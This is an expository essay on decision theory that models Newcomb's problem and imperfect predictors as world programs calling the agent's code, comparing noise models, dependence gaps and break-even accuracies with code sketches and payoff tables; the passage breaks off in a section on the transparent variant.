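# Modelling imperfect predictors in programs that call the agent

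## What is a world program, and how does an exact predictor fit into it?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given its preferences over outcomes and its beliefs about how its options lead to them. Most textbook problems concern dice, weather or markets, which do not respond to how one person reasons. In a smaller group of problems, a predictor forecasts the agent's choice and acts on the forecast before the agent chooses. One way of analysing these problems, developed from 2009 onwards on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning, is to write the entire situation as a computer program, with the agent's decision procedure as a subroutine, and ask which output of the subroutine makes the program return the most. A predictor who never errs takes one line to write, but one who is right nine times in ten is harder to write, and different ways of doing so can lead to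 different advice.

The standard case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a clear box holding K = 1,000 dollars and an opaque box holding either M = 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. It can take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to one-box, and otherwise left it empty. In the version discussed in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), she has been right 99 percent of the time.

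Three theories give the following advice.

- **Causal decision theory:** take both boxes, because the act cannot change what the opaque box already holds, and whatever chance p the agent gives to its being full, two-boxing is worth pM + K against pM.
- **Evidential decision theory:** take one box, because each act counts for as much as the outcomes it is evidence for, and one-boxing is strong evidence of a full box.
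- **Functional decision theory:** take one box, because the choice is the output of a fixed mathematical function, the predictor has worked out that same function with fair accuracy, and the output "one box" goes with a full box.

Yudkowsky and Soares count Wei Dai among those who had similar ideas before them. Dai's version is the one that turns decision problems into programs.

### Dai's framework

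In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) takes the perspective of a decision algorithm that has access to its own source code. That code is the agent program, S. It receives an input X, a string of bits encoding all of the agent's memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. Running S to see what it returns doesn't settle what Y should be, because the question is what S itself should be.

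Dai asks what follows if S, given X, returns Y instead of some other output Z. Every program that calls S on X receives Y at that point, and if the agent knows such a program's code, it can trace the difference through the lines after the call. Dai calls these effects computational consequences. They also include effects on programs that never call S but call another subroutine whose output is logically related to that of S. In the simplest case, the other subroutine has different code but always returns the same output as S, though Dai also allows for relations that are partial or hold only on some inputs. Dai treats the physical universe as one more program, a very large one with S running somewhere inside it.

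A program that describes a whole decision problem, calls S in one or more places and returns the agent's payoff is a world program. The agent may not know which world program it is in. It therefore carries a list of them, P1, P2 and so on, with a prior weight for each and a utility for each way in which they might run. When an input arrives, the agent looks through the programs on the list, forms for every candidate output a probability distribution over how they would all run if S returned that output, and picks the output with the highest expected utility. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, puts the rule in one line:

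EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

Here E is a joint record of how all the programs run, U(E) is its utility, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs run as E describes if S returns Y on input X. Dai calls M the "mathematical intuition". The agent has the code of every program on its list but has not run them, and often could not, so it faces logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the result of a computation whose code is fully known. Dai treats this as an open problem and does not say how to compute M. This omission doesn't matter when a world program is short, deterministic and calls S explicitly, because every value of M is then 0 or 1, but it starts to matter when predictors are imperfect.

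This procedure keeps every world program on the list after the input arrives. Dai's example is Counterfactual Mugging, in which a being called Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for 100 dollars. On tails, it pays the agent 10,000 dollars, provided it predicts that the agent would have handed over the 100 on heads. The agent starts with 100 dollars and sees heads. Dai does not specify Omega's prediction function, but suppose it runs S on the input "heads". If S returns "give" on that input, the agent ends with 0 after heads and 10,100 after tails, which averages 5,050. If S refuses, the agent ends with 100 either way. So S returns "give", although its input shows that the coin came up heads and the 10,000 dollars are out of reach. An agent that first discarded the tails case would compare 0 with 100 and refuse. Updateless reasoning means choosing the output that is best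 over all world programs at their prior weights, without discarding any after an observation.

Such an agent still uses evidence. Another of Dai's programs draws balls without replacement from an urn with five red and five white ones. It calls S before each draw for the probability of red, and scores the answer logarithmically. The best S returns 5/10 at first and 4/9 after a red ball has been drawn, as a Bayesian would. S receives the history of draws as input and can return different answers for different histories, so it needs no separate updating step before it chooses.

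### Newcomb's problem in a few lines

Vladimir Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, wrote Newcomb's problem as a tiny program with two calls to the agent. With S for the agent and the outputs in words, it comes to this:

```
def world():
    x = "a clear box with 1,000 and an opaque box"
    prediction = S(x)
    opaque = 1000000 if prediction == "one box" else 0
    choice = S(x)
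    return opaque if choice == "one box" else opaque + 1000
```

If S returns "one box" on x, the prediction is "one box", the opaque box receives 1,000,000, the agent takes only that box, and the program returns 1,000,000. If S returns "two boxes", the prediction is "two boxes", the opaque box stays empty, the agent takes both boxes, and the program returns 1,000, which is 999,000 less than in the first case.

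The usual payoff table for Newcomb's problem has four cells, but this program can reach only two of them. No output of S leads to the 1,001,000 for taking both boxes when the opaque one is full, or to the zero for taking only the opaque box when it is empty. To reach either result, the prediction line and the choice line would have to get different values from the same code on the same input, which is impossible because S is deterministic. An exact call is a line of the world program that runs S itself on the same input the agent faces, so its result always equals the agent's choice.

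When all the calls to S are visible, the agent can replace each one with a constant, run the resulting program, and keep the constant that gives the highest return. A commenter under Slepnev's post made this point, and Slepnev agreed that his own, more elaborate method adds little in such cases. His method is more useful when the predictor's code looks different from S. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov imagined a world program that contains agent1() and agent2() but not agent3(), the name by which the agent knows itself. If the agent can prove that the three functions always return the same value, it can reason as it would if the world program called agent3() directly. A predictor can therefore have the effect of an exact call without containing a literal copy of S, but its code must provably agree with S on the input in question.

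A causal decision theorist can accept every line of the program and still object to how the agent uses it. The prediction line has already returned its value by the time the choice line runs, so the theorist would hold that value fixed and vary only the second call. No deterministic S can produce that variation. But this settles only what the program returns for each S, and the theorist may accept those figures while denying that they bear on what is rational. The standard defence of two-boxing, which Yudkowsky and Soares trace to the philosopher James Joyce, is that Newcomb's problem simply rewards irrational people. They answer that the predictor reacts only to which decision an agent will make, not to how the agent reaches it, and that any agent that predictably takes one box gets the million. The program is consistent with their answer on this point at least, since it uses nothing about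 S except its output on x.

### One output or a whole policy

Dai's 2009 theory picks one output for the input that S has received. This is enough in Newcomb's problem, where S only ever receives one input, but the rule can go wrong when S might receive several.

LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent, and offers a choice between 10 and 20 dollars. She also simulates what the agent would have answered had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two answers differ. The agent should answer "20" in both cases. But suppose it has seen heads and is choosing only its answer to heads. It then needs a belief about what it would answer to tails. If it treats that answer as independent of its present one, and gives probability p to its being "20", then "20" has an expected value of 20p and "10" has an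 expected value of 10(1 − p), so it prefers "10" whenever p is below one third. An agent that starts with a low p on both sides of the coin will answer "10" in both cases and collect 10 dollars instead of 20. Neither call to S can fix this alone, because if only one answer changes, the two differ and the agent gets nothing.

Dai published a correction in 2010, and the two versions are now called UDT1 and UDT1.1, for updateless decision theory. UDT1.1 first calculates the expected utility of every complete mapping from inputs to outputs, without using the input it received, and chooses the best mapping. It then looks up the output for its actual input. In McAllister's notation, M now takes a whole mapping f in place of the pair X and Y, and the agent finds the f that maximises EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E) and returns f(X). The coin example has four mappings, worth 10, 20, 0 and 0 dollars, and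 the agent chooses the second.

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every possible observation. Choosing among whole policies can take a lot of computation, because two possible outputs and n possible inputs make 2ⁿ deterministic policies, but for problems with two or three inputs one can list them by hand. Choosing a policy rather than a single action matters when the agent sees something before choosing, such as the contents of the box, and the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing it. It makes no difference in the plain Newcomb's problem, where the agent sees nothing relevant before choosing.

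### Choosing by proof

S is a fixed piece of code that returns one thing, so it is unclear what it means to ask what would happen if S returned something else, or to say that the agent could have done otherwise. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes the problem this creates for evidential decision theory. Given a sufficiently accurate description of a deterministic world, every action but one has probability zero, and probabilities conditional on an event of probability zero are undefined.

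Slepnev's post gives an answer that needs no probabilities. His agent has the source code of the world program and of itself. It searches, up to some maximum length, for proofs of statements of the form "if S returns A, then world() returns U". It then returns the A paired with the largest U it found. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can easily prove, without examining the code of S, that "one box" implies 1,000,000 and "two boxes" implies 1,000, so it returns "one box".

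S does not in fact return "two boxes", and in ordinary logic a false premise implies everything, so the statement "if S returns 'two boxes', the program returns a billion" is vacuously true. But the search cannot find a proof of this statement if the proof system is consistent. Suppose it did. A billion would be the largest value found, so S would return "two boxes". The premise would then be true, and the proof would establish that world() returns a billion. But with that output world() returns 1,000. The system would have proved a falsehood about a short computation, which consistent arithmetic cannot do. The agent cannot make this argument in advance, because the argument assumes that the proof system is consistent and the system cannot prove that about itself. The agent considers both outputs without learning that one of them is impossible.

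The method suits exact calls because the link from the agent's output to its payoff holds without exception, so it can be proved. With an imperfect predictor there may be no such link to prove, and the natural step is to have the agent assign probabilities to the same conditional statements. A comment under Slepnev's post shows how this can fail. Suppose a program returns 1,000 if the agent picks action 1 and 5 if it picks action 2, and the agent is 99 percent confident that action 1 implies a return of 1 and that action 2 implies a return of 5. It picks action 2 and gets 5. Both beliefs were true, but the first was true only because the agent never took action 1. Accurate beliefs about such conditionals therefore don't guarantee a good choice. The agent's beliefs about actions it doesn't take must also reflect how the world program works, and when that program includes an unreliable predictor,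 somebody has to specify how the predictor works.

### The 90 percent predictor

Yudkowsky and Soares have their agent consider just two possibilities, one-boxing with a box that is 99 percent likely to be full and two-boxing with a box that is 99 percent likely to be empty. They write that an imperfect model weakens the tie between prediction and action but does not remove it, and they compare the situation to two calculators working on the same sum, one of which a cosmic ray might have struck. Soares and Fallenstein discuss a Prisoner's Dilemma in which both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Against an opponent who makes the same move as the agent 90 percent of the time, they think it prudent to cooperate. Cooperation does have the higher expected payoff, at 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, compared with 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2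 for defection. But this calculation assumes that the opponent would be 90 percent likely to match the agent whichever move the agent made.

In a world program, that assumption has to be written into the code, and the program above does not allow it. S is deterministic and the prediction is an exact call to it, so the hit rate, the share of cases in which the prediction matches the choice, is 100 percent for every possible S. Letting the agent randomize does not help much. If S one-boxes with probability 0.9 and randomizes independently at each call, the prediction matches the choice 82 percent of the time, but the misses come from the agent's own randomizing, and it can eliminate them by choosing deterministically. Modelling a predictor who makes errors of her own requires a different prediction line.

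The prediction line can reach a hit rate of 90 percent in several ways. It can keep the exact call to S and flip the result with a 10 percent chance. It can run a simplified agent, S', which sees less than S or stops after fewer steps, and which agrees with S in nine cases out of ten. Or it can run a separate program, Q, that never calls S but correlates with it, as a psychologist's questionnaire might. The hit rate is how often the prediction matches the choices agents actually make. It doesn't determine what the prediction line would have returned if S had given the other output, which an updateless agent needs to know before it can choose.

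## How is 90 percent accuracy written as noise?

To choose between the boxes, S needs two numbers that the hit rate does not supply: the chance a that the opaque box is full if S outputs "one box", and the chance b that it is full if S outputs "two boxes". One-boxing is worth aM on average and two-boxing is worth bM + K, so one-boxing is better exactly when

a − b > K/M = 0.001.

The difference a − b is the dependence gap. With Newcomb's usual payoffs, any gap above a tenth of a percentage point favours one-boxing. A predictor with 90 percent accuracy can have a gap above or below that threshold.

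### Two predictors who are right 90 percent of the time

Suppose a predictor has a 0.9 chance of being right whichever output S gives. Then a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, so one-boxing is worth 900,000 and two-boxing is worth 101,000. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) gives the same two figures for a predictor of this kind.

Now suppose the predictor examines nobody. She knows that 90 percent of people one-box, so she always predicts "one box" and fills the opaque box. She too is right 90 percent of the time. But a and b are both 1, so the gap is zero, and two-boxing pays 1,001,000 while one-boxing pays 1,000,000. In the world program, her prediction line is the constant "one box", with no call to S.

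In *Is causal decision theory plus self modification enough*, a discussion on LessWrong, one commenter argued that an accuracy below 100 percent leaves Newcomb's problem underspecified. The commenter wrote that the agent should two-box if the predictor relies on psychological tests from the agent's childhood, but one-box if she runs a perfect simulation and then adds random noise. Another commenter objected that if people used this reasoning to beat the predictor consistently, her accuracy couldn't be 90 percent. Someone replied by asking, what if only 10 percent of people use it? That is possible with the predictor who always says "one box". If a tenth of the population takes both boxes, each of them leaves with 1,001,000 dollars, and her accuracy is still 90 percent.

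Let q be the share of people who one-box, r₁ the share of one-boxers whom the predictor gets right, and r₂ the share of two-boxers whom she gets right. Her overall hit rate is qr₁ + (1 − q)r₂. The probability of finding a full box is higher for one-boxers than for two-boxers by r₁ + r₂ − 1, which does not depend on q. Neal reports that the philosopher Isaac Levi took "highly accurate" to describe the overall hit rate and concluded that the problem has no determinate solution. Neal responds by requiring r₁ = r₂, arguing that this captures the predictor's skill whatever mix of people she meets. This requirement is reasonable, but the 90 percent figure does not imply it.

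One of Neal's examples shows how much the two measures can differ. A predictor sorts people into two groups. The large group is 80 percent of the population, and 5 percent of its members one-box. The small group is the other 20 percent, and 55 percent of its members one-box. Overall, 15 percent of people one-box. She could predict the majority choice in each group, or she could equalise her two accuracies by predicting "one box" for everyone in the small group and for a random 13.9 percent of the large one. The last row of the table adds a predictor who predicts "two boxes" for everybody.

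| Prediction rule | One-boxers right (r₁) | Two-boxers right (r₂) | Hit rate | r₁ + r₂ − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority choice in each group | 73.3% | 89.4% | 87% | 0.63 |
| Equalised accuracies | 77.0% | 77.0% | 77% | 0.54 |
| Always "two boxes" | 0% | 100% | 85% | 0 |

The constant predictor has a better hit rate than the one with equalised accuracies, although her predictions carry no information about anyone.

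The last column compares people who chose differently, so it is still not the dependence gap a − b, which compares two outputs of the same S. Neal's predictor uses categories such as education and height and never runs anybody's reasoning, so a world program could reproduce every frequency in the table with a prediction line that stays the same whatever S returns. Deriving a and b from the frequencies requires a further assumption about how the prediction line works.

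The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky gave their participants both conditional figures. As Neal recounts their 1992 experiment, they told 40 people that a computer program, which did not in fact exist, had predicted whether they would take only a box that might contain 250 points or take that box plus another 20 points. They said that so far 92 percent of those who took the single box had found the 250 points, compared with 17 percent of those who took both. If a = 0.92 and b = 0.17, the gap is 0.75, far above the 20/250 = 0.08 needed to favour one box with these payoffs, and the expected score is 230 points for taking one box and 62.5 for taking both. Of the participants, 65 percent took one box.

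### Flipping the result of an exact call

The noise model fixes a and b by writing the error into the program. It keeps the exact call to S and adds a step that sometimes reverses the result:

```
def world():
    x = "a clear box with 1,000 and an opaque box"
    prediction = S(x)
    if chance(0.1):
        prediction = opposite(prediction)
    opaque = 1000000 if prediction == "one box" else 0
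    choice = S(x)
    return opaque if choice == "one box" else opaque + 1000
```

Here chance(0.1) is true one time in ten, independently of S, and opposite() swaps "one box" and "two boxes". If S returns "one box", the box is full nine times in ten, so the program returns 900,000 on average. If S returns "two boxes", the prediction is "two boxes" nine times in ten and "one box" otherwise, so the program returns on average 1,000 plus a tenth of a million, or 101,000. The hit rate is enough to settle the matter here, though it was not before, because it is 90 percent for every deterministic S and therefore for any population of such programs.

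Equivalently, instead of flipping the result one time in ten, the predictor can use the exact call with probability 0.8 and otherwise ignore S and toss a fair coin. Half of the tosses are right by luck, which adds 0.1 and brings the accuracy to 0.9. For any accuracy r above one half, the equivalent mixture is an exact call with probability 2r − 1 and a coin toss with probability 2 − 2r. The dependence gap is r − (1 − r) = 2r − 1, which is the probability of the exact call.

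The coin version shows why one-boxing wins by so much. Eight times in ten, S faces an exact predictor, and one-boxing earns 999,000 more than two-boxing. Two times in ten, a coin determines the prediction, and two-boxing earns 1,000 more. On average, one-boxing earns 0.8 × 999,000 − 0.2 × 1,000 = 799,000 more, which is also the difference between 900,000 and 101,000. The causal decision theorist's argument is correct in the coin cases, where the contents of the box are independent of S, but two-boxing's advantage in those cases adds only 200 dollars to its overall average.

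The two outputs can have different error rates. Let e₁ be the chance of a flip when S returns "one box" and e₂ the chance when it returns "two boxes". Then a = 1 − e₁, b = e₂, and the gap is 1 − e₁ − e₂. An exact predictor has e₁ = e₂ = 0. The predictor who always says "one box" has e₁ = 0 and e₂ = 1, so in this notation she is a noisy predictor whose errors all fall on two-boxers. People who describe a predictor as "90 percent accurate with random errors" usually mean e₁ = e₂ = 0.1, but it is worth checking.

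### Break-even accuracy

With symmetric errors, one-boxing is better when 2r − 1 > K/M, which is to say when

r > 1/2 + K/(2M) = 0.5005.

| Accuracy r | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 900,000 | 101,000 |
| 0.6 | 600,000 | 401,000 |
| 0.5005 | 500,500 | 500,500 |
| 0.5 | 500,000 | 501,000 |

The threshold is low because the opaque box may hold a thousand times as much as the clear one. Neal notes that some versions of the problem cut this ratio to 100 or 10. At a ratio of 10, one-boxing is better only if the predictor is right more than 55 percent of the time. If the two boxes could hold equal amounts, not even a perfect predictor would make one-boxing strictly better. A predictor that is wrong 90 percent of the time has a gap of −0.8, and S should two-box for 901,000 rather than one-box for 100,000. The flip version can express such a predictor,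 but the coin version can't, because the chance of an exact call would have to be negative.

Some people expect a higher threshold. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60 percent of the time, and he thought it crucial that the predictor be almost certain to be correct. Neal expects that many people would still take one box at 60 percent. Lewis (1979) thought the predictor didn't need to be extremely reliable, since the disagreement between conceptions of rationality arises even when the agent thinks the predictive process is quite poor. The arithmetic of the noise model supports Lewis, because the margin in favour of one-boxing shrinks as accuracy falls from 100 percent to 50.05 percent but never reverses.

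*Purely Bayesian counterfactuals* (2020) also arrives at a threshold, but it starts from the predictor's evidence rather than her error rate. It proves that the better choice depends on the player's prior about what additional data the predictor has. A player who does not expect those data to reduce the predictor's uncertainty about the decision enough will prefer two boxes, and a player who believes that they make her nearly omniscient will prefer one. In the noise model, the programmer sets the predictor's uncertainty directly by choosing the flip chance.

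One can calculate these averages without accepting them as a guide to action. Neal holds that two-boxing is right in every version that someone could build today, and uses the 50.05 percent figure only to mark where evidential and causal decision theory start to disagree.

### Where the random bit comes from

S and the world programs so far have all been deterministic, so the call to chance(0.1) needs explaining. One option is to give the world program an extra input, a random bit that equals 1 with probability 0.1, and average its returns over the bit's two values. The other is to put two deterministic programs on the agent's list. The prediction is S(x) in *keep*, which has prior weight 0.9, and the opposite of S(x) in *flip*, which has prior weight 0.1.

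| World program | Weight | S returns "one box" | S returns "two boxes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep | 0.9 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| flip | 0.1 | 0 | 1,001,000 |
| Weighted average | | 900,000 | 101,000 |

An updateless agent computes the bottom row in either case, so the two options are equivalent for it. The second has the advantage that S's output again determines every line of every program. The agent can trace each program as it would a perfect Newcomb's problem, and the only probabilities it needs are the two prior weights. The exact program reaches only two of the four cells in Newcomb's payoff table, and *flip* reaches the other two by leaving the box empty for a one-boxer and filling it for a two-boxer.

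The coin version can also be written as three weighted programs. In *exact*, with weight 0.8, the prediction is S(x). In *always one* and *always two*, with weight 0.1 each, the prediction is fixed at one-boxing and two-boxing respectively. One-boxing yields 1,000,000 in *exact*, 1,000,000 in *always one* and 0 in *always two*. Two-boxing yields 1,000, 1,001,000 and 1,000. The weighted averages are again 900,000 for one-boxing and 101,000 for two-boxing.

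So a two-program list and a three-program list describe the same 90 percent predictor. As long as S can't tell which program it is in, the two lists are equivalent for any choice it makes.

### When the agent sees the error bit

Now suppose that, before choosing, S learns whether an error has occurred. The error bit becomes part of S's input, and the prediction line calls S on that same input. S can then choose separately for "no error" and "error", which makes four policies. They have the following values with the *keep* and *flip* programs.

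| Output on "no error" | Output on "error" | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| one box | one box | 900,000 |
| two boxes | two boxes | 101,000 |
| one box | two boxes | 1,000,100 |
| two boxes | one box | 900 |

The third policy is the best. When there is no error, S one-boxes and gets 1,000,000. When there is an error, S two-boxes, so the exact call returns "two boxes" and the error turns this into a prediction of "one box". The million then goes into the opaque box, and S collects 1,001,000. The average is 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 1,001,000 = 1,000,100, which is 100 more than S could get from a perfect predictor. The opaque box is always full, but the prediction is still right 90 percent of the time, because it differs from the choice only when the bit indicates an error.

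In the coin version, S one-boxes for 1,000,000 dollars if it sees that it is in *exact*. In the other two programs the prediction is a constant, so S two-boxes and gets 1,001,000 from *always one* and 1,000 from *always two*. The average is 800,000 + 100,100 + 100 = 900,200. Seeing the bit is therefore worth only 200 dollars when errors are coin tosses, compared with 100,100 dollars when they were flips.

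The reason is what the program does with S when the noise occurs. After a flip, the prediction still depends completely on S, but in reverse, so an agent who knows about the flip can use it to fill the box. A coin toss doesn't depend on S at all, so the best the agent can do is pick up the extra 1,000. Two models with the same hit rate, the same a and the same b can therefore give different results once the agent learns more. Specifying only the 90 percent and the symmetry is enough for the plain problem but not for this one.

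Updateless reasoning and ordinary updating agree here. The program with an error calls S only on the input that contains "error", so S's answer to that input has no effect on its return anywhere else. The agent therefore loses nothing by considering each input separately. This argument would not apply if the agent saw the boxes' contents, because they depend on S's output as well as on the bit.

### Repeated errors

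The source of the noise also matters when there is more than one prediction. For example, two predictors, each 90 percent accurate, might examine the agent, with the million going into the opaque box only if both predict "one box".

If one bit governs both predictors, perhaps because they work from the same faulty recording, they are right or wrong together. The box is then full with chance a = 0.9 when S one-boxes and b = 0.1 when it two-boxes, as with a single predictor. If each predictor has her own independent bit, then a = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and b = 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. In code, the program draws a shared bit once before both calls, and independent bits once after each call. Written as a list of deterministic programs, the shared case needs two programs, with weights 0.9 and 0.1, and the independent case needs four, with weights 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01.

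One-boxing is worth 900,000 with shared errors and 810,000 with independent ones. Two-boxing is worth 101,000 and 11,000 respectively. S does better with shared errors whichever output it gives, but its reason for one-boxing is equally strong in both cases. The gap is 0.8 and the margin is 799,000 in each. The two gaps are equal for any r, since r² − (1 − r)² = r − (1 − r) = 2r − 1.

The coincidence does not extend beyond two predictors. With n independent predictors who must all say "one box", the gap is rⁿ − (1 − r)ⁿ. For r = 0.9, it falls to 0.728 with three predictors and 0.349 with ten. With 65 it is about 0.00106, just above the threshold, and one-boxing is worth about 1,061 dollars against 1,000. With 66 it is about 0.00096, and S should two-box. If all 66 share a single bit, each is still right 90 percent of the time, but the gap stays at 0.8 and S should one-box.

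A different rule for filling the box can widen the gap instead. If three independent predictors vote and the majority decides, then a = 0.972 and b = 0.028, so the gap is 0.944, larger than for any of the three alone. If the predictors all make the same errors, voting doesn't change the gap.

### Drawing first and conditioning afterwards

The flip program gets the prediction from S and then applies the error. Another way to write an imperfect predictor is to draw the prediction and the choice separately, then throw away the runs in which they disagree. *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems* (Di Lavore, Jacobs and Román, 2024) does this in a small language with two main instructions. One samples a value from a distribution, and the other, OBSERVE, deletes all runs that fail a stated condition. In the paper's example, one box always holds 1 dollar and the other holds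 either 10 dollars or nothing.

For a perfect predictor, the program draws a prediction and a choice, each uniformly from the two options, and keeps only the runs where they are equal. In those runs, one-boxers get 10 dollars and two-boxers get 1.

To model a predictor that is right 80 percent of the time, the program adds a variable for correctness. This variable is true with probability 4/5 if the prediction and choice match and 1/5 if they don't, and the program then conditions on it being true. The two matching combinations then have weight 1/5 each, and the two mismatches have weight 1/20 each. Among one-boxers, the box is therefore full with probability 4/5, and one-boxing is worth 8 dollars. Among two-boxers, it is full with probability 1/5, and two-boxing is worth 1/5 × 11 + 4/5 × 1 = 3 dollars. An exact call to the agent, with the result flipped with probability 0.2, gives the same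 two values.

But the agreement depends on the first line, where the prediction is equally likely to be "one box" or "two boxes". Let π be the prior chance of drawing "one box" as the prediction. After conditioning,

a = 0.8π / (0.8π + 0.2(1 − π)) and b = 0.2π / (0.2π + 0.8(1 − π)).

| Prior π on predicting "one box" | a | b | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 8.00 | 3.00 |
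| 0.9 | 0.973 | 0.692 | 9.73 | 7.92 |
| 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.961 | 9.97 | 10.61 |

At π = 0.99 the recommendation reverses. Nearly all the initial predictions are "one box", so among the surviving runs that choose "two boxes", wrong predictions outnumber correct ones, even though a mismatch is only a quarter as likely to survive as a match. The hit rate among all surviving runs is 80 percent in every row, provided the choice is still a uniform draw. Di Lavore and colleagues use only the uniform prior, which is a natural default. Their perfect case does not depend on it, because conditioning on an exact match gives a = 1 and b = 0 for every π strictly between 0 and 1. With an imperfect predictor, however, the recommendation depends on the prior, which the problem description does not specify.

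The flip model needs no such prior. Its prediction has no distribution until S has an output, and the error rate then determines that distribution. One can also write this model in the language of Di Lavore and colleagues by drawing the choice first and then drawing a prediction that copies it with chance 4/5. This needs no OBSERVE statement for correctness, and the result is 8 against 3 whatever people choose or predictors tend to expect.

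### A running version of the coin model

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses a noisy predictor in an experiment. Reinforcement learning trains an agent with rewards, usually on the assumption that the environment responds to the agent's actions and not to the policy behind them. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory for cases where the agent cannot put sensible probabilities on some of its hypotheses. The agent keeps a set of these hypotheses and picks the policy with the best worst-case expected value.

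In their version of Newcomb's problem, the clear box holds 1 dollar and the opaque box 10 dollars or nothing. The agent selects a chance p of one-boxing from a grid of candidate policies, and then samples an action from the policy it selected. The environment receives the policy as well as the action. A predictor of accuracy α, between 0.5 and 1, reads the policy and predicts one-boxing with probability

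p(2α − 1) + 0.5(2 − 2α).

This is the coin version of the noise model. With chance 2α − 1 the prediction follows the agent's policy, and with chance 2 − 2α it is a fair coin. (For an agent that randomises, α is no longer the hit rate: at p = 0.5, half the predictions match the choice whatever α is.) Multiplying the chance of a full box by 10 and adding 1 − p for the clear box gives an expected reward of

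11 − 10α + p(20α − 11).

The reward is linear in p, so the agent should always one-box if α is above 0.55 and always two-box if it is below. At exactly 0.55 every policy earns 5.5. This threshold is the one given by the earlier break-even formula with K/M = 0.1.

Aryal and colleagues found that over 1,000 episodes their agent consistently chose the optimal policy and earned the corresponding reward, two-boxing below the threshold and one-boxing above it. They contrast it with a causal decision theorist, who would always two-box and so earn an average of 2 dollars at α = 0.9, where one-boxing earns 9. They grant that an evidential decision theorist would also one-box, but for what they consider the wrong reason.

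The experiment confirms that the agent can solve the noise model when given it, but doesn't test whether an agent could discover the model. Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the full table of rewards and the predictor's accuracy, and they note that there is nothing to learn in this part of their work. The worst-case rule also has little effect when the agent knows the environment completely. It would be harder for the agent to work out a and b from a record of predictions and choices. A high hit rate in that record would not be enough, because a predictor who always says "one box" can have one too.

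### Is accuracy irrelevant?

In *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, Wolpert and Benford (2010) claim to show that the accuracy of the prediction is irrelevant, which would mean that this attention to error rates is misplaced. They describe two reasoners who are playing different games without realising it. Fearful, who takes one box, thinks the predictor fixes the chance of each prediction given each choice, and the player fixes only the chances of the choices. Realist, who takes both boxes, thinks the predictor fixes the chances of the predictions outright, and the player then chooses independently of the prediction.

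Their proof that nobody can play both games at once assumes that the prediction matches the choice with chance α, whichever choice the player makes. It also assumes that the player sometimes makes each choice, one-boxing with chance z₁ and two-boxing with chance z₂. Given a prediction of "two boxes", the odds of two-boxing to one-boxing are αz₂ to (1 − α)z₁. Given a prediction of "one box", they are (1 − α)z₂ to αz₁. If the choice is independent of the prediction, as Realist supposes, these odds must be equal, so α² = (1 − α)² and hence α = 1/2. The two games are therefore incompatible for any α above one half, unless the player always makes the same choice.

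The proof is sound, and it works as well for 51 percent accuracy as for 100. It shows that accuracy doesn't affect whether the games are compatible. Accuracy can still affect which choice pays more, but only in Fearful's game. In Realist's game, two-boxing is worth 1,000 more whatever the predictor does. Fearful should take one box only if accuracy is above 50.05 percent, a threshold inside the range that Wolpert and Benford treat as uniform. At α = 0.9 Fearful should take one box. At α = 0.5002 the games are still incompatible, as the proof requires, but Fearful should take both, for an expected 500,800 against 500,200.

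The exception for a player who always makes the same choice deserves more attention than it gets, because a deterministic S is such a player. Its choice is trivially independent of the prediction, but the flip program violates Realist's other assumption, that the predictor sets the chances of her predictions without regard to the player. The program predicts "one box" with probability 0.9 if S returns "one box" and 0.1 if S returns "two boxes". It is thus an instance of Fearful's game, while a program with a constant or a plain coin in its prediction line is an instance of Realist's. Wolpert and Benford are right that Newcomb's problem has no definite answer until the game is specified, which the prediction line does in a world program. Neal objects that Realist's game is not a reading of Newcomb's problem, because it discards the problem's defining feature, the predictor's skill.

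In a footnote, Wolpert and Benford imagine a player who may first choose which of the two games to play. If the predictor in Fearful's game is perfect, that game is worth 1,000,000, so the player should prefer Realist's game only if the chance that the box there is full is above 0.999. If the predictor in Fearful's game is 90 percent accurate, the same comparison gives a cut-off of 0.899.

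## What does noise change when the agent sees the boxes first?

In the transparent Newcomb's problem, S sees whether the large box holds the million before choosing. The predictor has to forecast what S would do on seeing the box full, or on seeing it empty. She cannot simply fill it for agents who will end up taking it alone, because some agents would take both boxes if they saw it full and only the large one if they saw it empty, and she would be wrong about them either way. Whoever writes the world program therefore has to choose "full" or "empty" as the input for the predictor's call to S, and the choice affects what noise does.

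### A predictor who asks about a full box

Here the prediction line calls S on "full" and flips the result one time in ten:

```
def world():
    prediction = S("full")
    if chance(0.1):
        prediction = opposite(prediction)
    large = 1000000 if prediction == "one box" else 0
    choice = S("full" if large > 0 else "empty")
    return large if choice == "one box" else large + 1000
```

S can receive two inputs, so it has four policies. The last column of the table shows how often the prediction, after any flip, matches what the agent does.

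| On "full" | On "empty" | Exact call | With flips | Prediction matches choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one box | one box | 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 90% |
| one box | two boxes | 1,000,000 | 900,100 | 100% |
| two boxes | two boxes | 1,000 | 101,000 | 90% |
| two boxes | one box | 0 | 100,100 | 0% |

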